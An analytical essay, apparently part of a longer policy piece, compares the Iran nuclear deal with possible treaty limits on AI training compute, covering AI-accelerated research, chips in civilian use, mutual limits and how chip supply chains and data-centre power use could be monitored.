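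Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that Anthropic has strengthened its defences against distillation and that American companies now hide more of their models' reasoning. These changes, together with tighter rules on renting chips to Chinese companies, could widen Chinese models' lag to as much as nine months. Many people believe distillation explains much of China's recent progress, but several leading Chinese laboratories deny it. If they are right, the defences will achieve less. The defences also don't prevent distillation from open models.

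### AI speeds up AI research

A stock of low-enriched uranium saves Iran some enrichment work, but it doesn't make the centrifuges faster. An AI model, by contrast, can write code, run experiments and help find better training methods for its successor.

The companies building these models say this is already happening. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that its model Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged in May. In September it said that Claude led 26 percent of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of the work Claude led. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced an "automated research intern" that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

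None of this shows that AI can sustain its own progress. AI that writes most of the code doesn't make research five times as fast if people still have to choose the questions and check the results. OpenAI says people still set its research priorities. People also had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that its agents completed successfully, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents questions from two unpublished research projects. The agents did all the engineering, but the projects' original authors rejected both results.

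The need for chips also limits the feedback. Most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*. An AI that proposed ten times as many ideas would still need chips to test them. In a model of AI progress, Gan assumes that quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace of research at a given level of capability.

But the same model shows how feedback could lead governments to misjudge how much time they have left. Gan follows AI from the point where it automates machine learning engineering to the point where it surpasses human scientists in every field. With the same amount of compute, research is ten times as fast at the end of this period as at the start. At full speed, the period lasts 18 months, with the first half of the progress taking about 15 months and the second half about three. A government that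 watched the first half and assumed a steady pace, as the basic breakout equation does, would expect the second half to take another 15 months. These numbers are assumptions for a scenario, not forecasts.

Because of this feedback, a breakout estimate is less reliable if it treats the permitted model only as a head start. The model might also shorten the remaining work, so drafters should test it on AI research tasks before they permit it. The feedback also weakens limits on research. MIRI proposes interviewing and tracking researchers, but this becomes less useful if a small group can hand much of its research to AI.

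### Chips in civilian use

Before the deal, Iran had nearly 20,000 centrifuges in a state programme that supplied almost none of the country's electricity. Companies own 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, about a thousand times as many, and use them for ordinary business as well as training. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) cites Kissinger and Allison's point that governments led the development of nuclear weapons, while private companies are leading AI.

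A cap based on civilian need would therefore be very loose. By the earlier calculation, 200,000 H100s, equal in number to only 1 percent of the world's frontier chips, could perform 10^26 FLOP in 15 days. Iran's claim that it needed 190,000 SWU caused the same problem, but the other parties could point out that Iran didn't need that capacity yet, which nobody could say about chips already serving customers.

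Inspections of AI compute would also expose more than nuclear inspections do. Sastry and colleagues warn that inspectors counting chips might see other sensitive information, and that current techniques for monitoring what the chips are doing are probably too intrusive to use between countries. Gan cites Coe and Vaynman's argument that arms control is rare because the openness needed to verify it can threaten a country's security.

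But civilian use of AI doesn't require the freedom to train whatever model one likes. Under the Iran deal, the Bushehr reactor could run on foreign fuel without Iran enriching any. Similarly, companies could keep running permitted models in monitored data centres while the treaty restricted training there. Sastry and colleagues would also exempt small-scale computing and chips not meant for AI from the controls, so most businesses and households wouldn't be affected.

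This difference weakens the case for a low cap on total chips more than the case for monitoring large clusters. But if the parties leave millions of chips in use, the safety of the arrangement depends on inspectors quickly noticing when someone switches chips from serving customers to training, much as the safety of a large enrichment plant would have depended on inspectors noticing a diversion.

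### Limits on both sides

The Iran deal set limits on Iran's nuclear programme but not on those of the six powers. Iran accepted this in return for sanctions relief. The United States and China hold the most AI chips, and neither could expect the other to accept limits alone. In a deal to limit AI compute, both would have to write the rules, follow them and enforce them.

Rivals have agreed to mutual limits before. Scher and colleagues cite the 1991 Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, which barred the United States and the Soviet Union from deploying more than 6,000 nuclear warheads each. Gan argues that both sides could gain from a mutual pause, since each would face less risk of catastrophe and spend less on AI development without falling behind the other. Both could also continue safety research.

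Evenly matched rivals would find it harder to maintain such a pause. If the follower in Gan's example had as much computing power as the leader, it could secretly catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Halving the price of monitoring extends cooperation from 18.9 months to 31.8, while doubling it makes cooperation impossible from the start.

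A mutual deal has an advantage over the Iran deal because each side's main reward is the other's restraint, so neither depends on a promise of trade or banking that a new government could withdraw. But if one side leaves, the other will probably resume development, and both will lose the benefit. This weakens the treaty's enforcement more than it weakens any particular cap.

Limits on AI compute might also take too long to negotiate. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* makes this point about military AI, and concludes that it may be too early for arms control. It favours building confidence through openness, without agreed limits. The Iran negotiators took almost 20 months to go from the interim accord to the final text. If the computing needed for a given capability fell threefold a year, it would fall about sixfold in that time. An interim freeze on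 new clusters would help, as the 2013 accord did by stopping Iran from installing more centrifuges, but it wouldn't stop algorithms from improving.

### Where AI limits would be easier

Chips have a much narrower supply chain than centrifuges. Sastry and colleagues report that each of the dual-use goods controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while some steps in making advanced chips depend on one company. Brundage similarly contrasts the world's one TSMC and one ASML with its nine nuclear powers. ASML makes only about 60 of its most advanced lithography machines a year, at $200 million to $400 million each. Inspectors could track every one of these machines, but they could never track all the metal tubes and carbon fibre that might go into a centrifuge.

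Chips also have no natural source. Iran mined its own uranium, so inspectors had to watch the mills as well as the enrichment plants. A country that wants advanced chips has to get them from one of a few factories or build its own industry, which most countries have never managed to do.

These advantages help with limiting new chips but not with limiting the millions already sold. They may also shrink if governments use them. Sastry and colleagues warned that American export controls encourage other countries to build a supply chain without American parts. DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, is now trying to move to Huawei's chips, according to Tom's Hardware. A treaty that included China could put Chinese factories under inspection too, which export controls can't do.

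Large AI clusters are easier to see than centrifuge plants because they use so much electricity. A cluster of 8,000 H100s could perform 10^26 FLOP in a year and might go unnoticed by satellites, but doing the same work in a month would take about 96,000 H100s and nearly 100 megawatts. A country that wanted to keep its cluster hidden would therefore have to accept a slower breakout.

Chips are harder than uranium to detect in transit. Uranium is radioactive, so border guards can detect it and inspectors can check its composition from its radiation. AI chips give off nothing that distinguishes them from other electronics. Sastry and colleagues suggest serial numbers and tamper-proof markings, which would help inspectors identify a chip they had already found but not find one hidden in a shipment.
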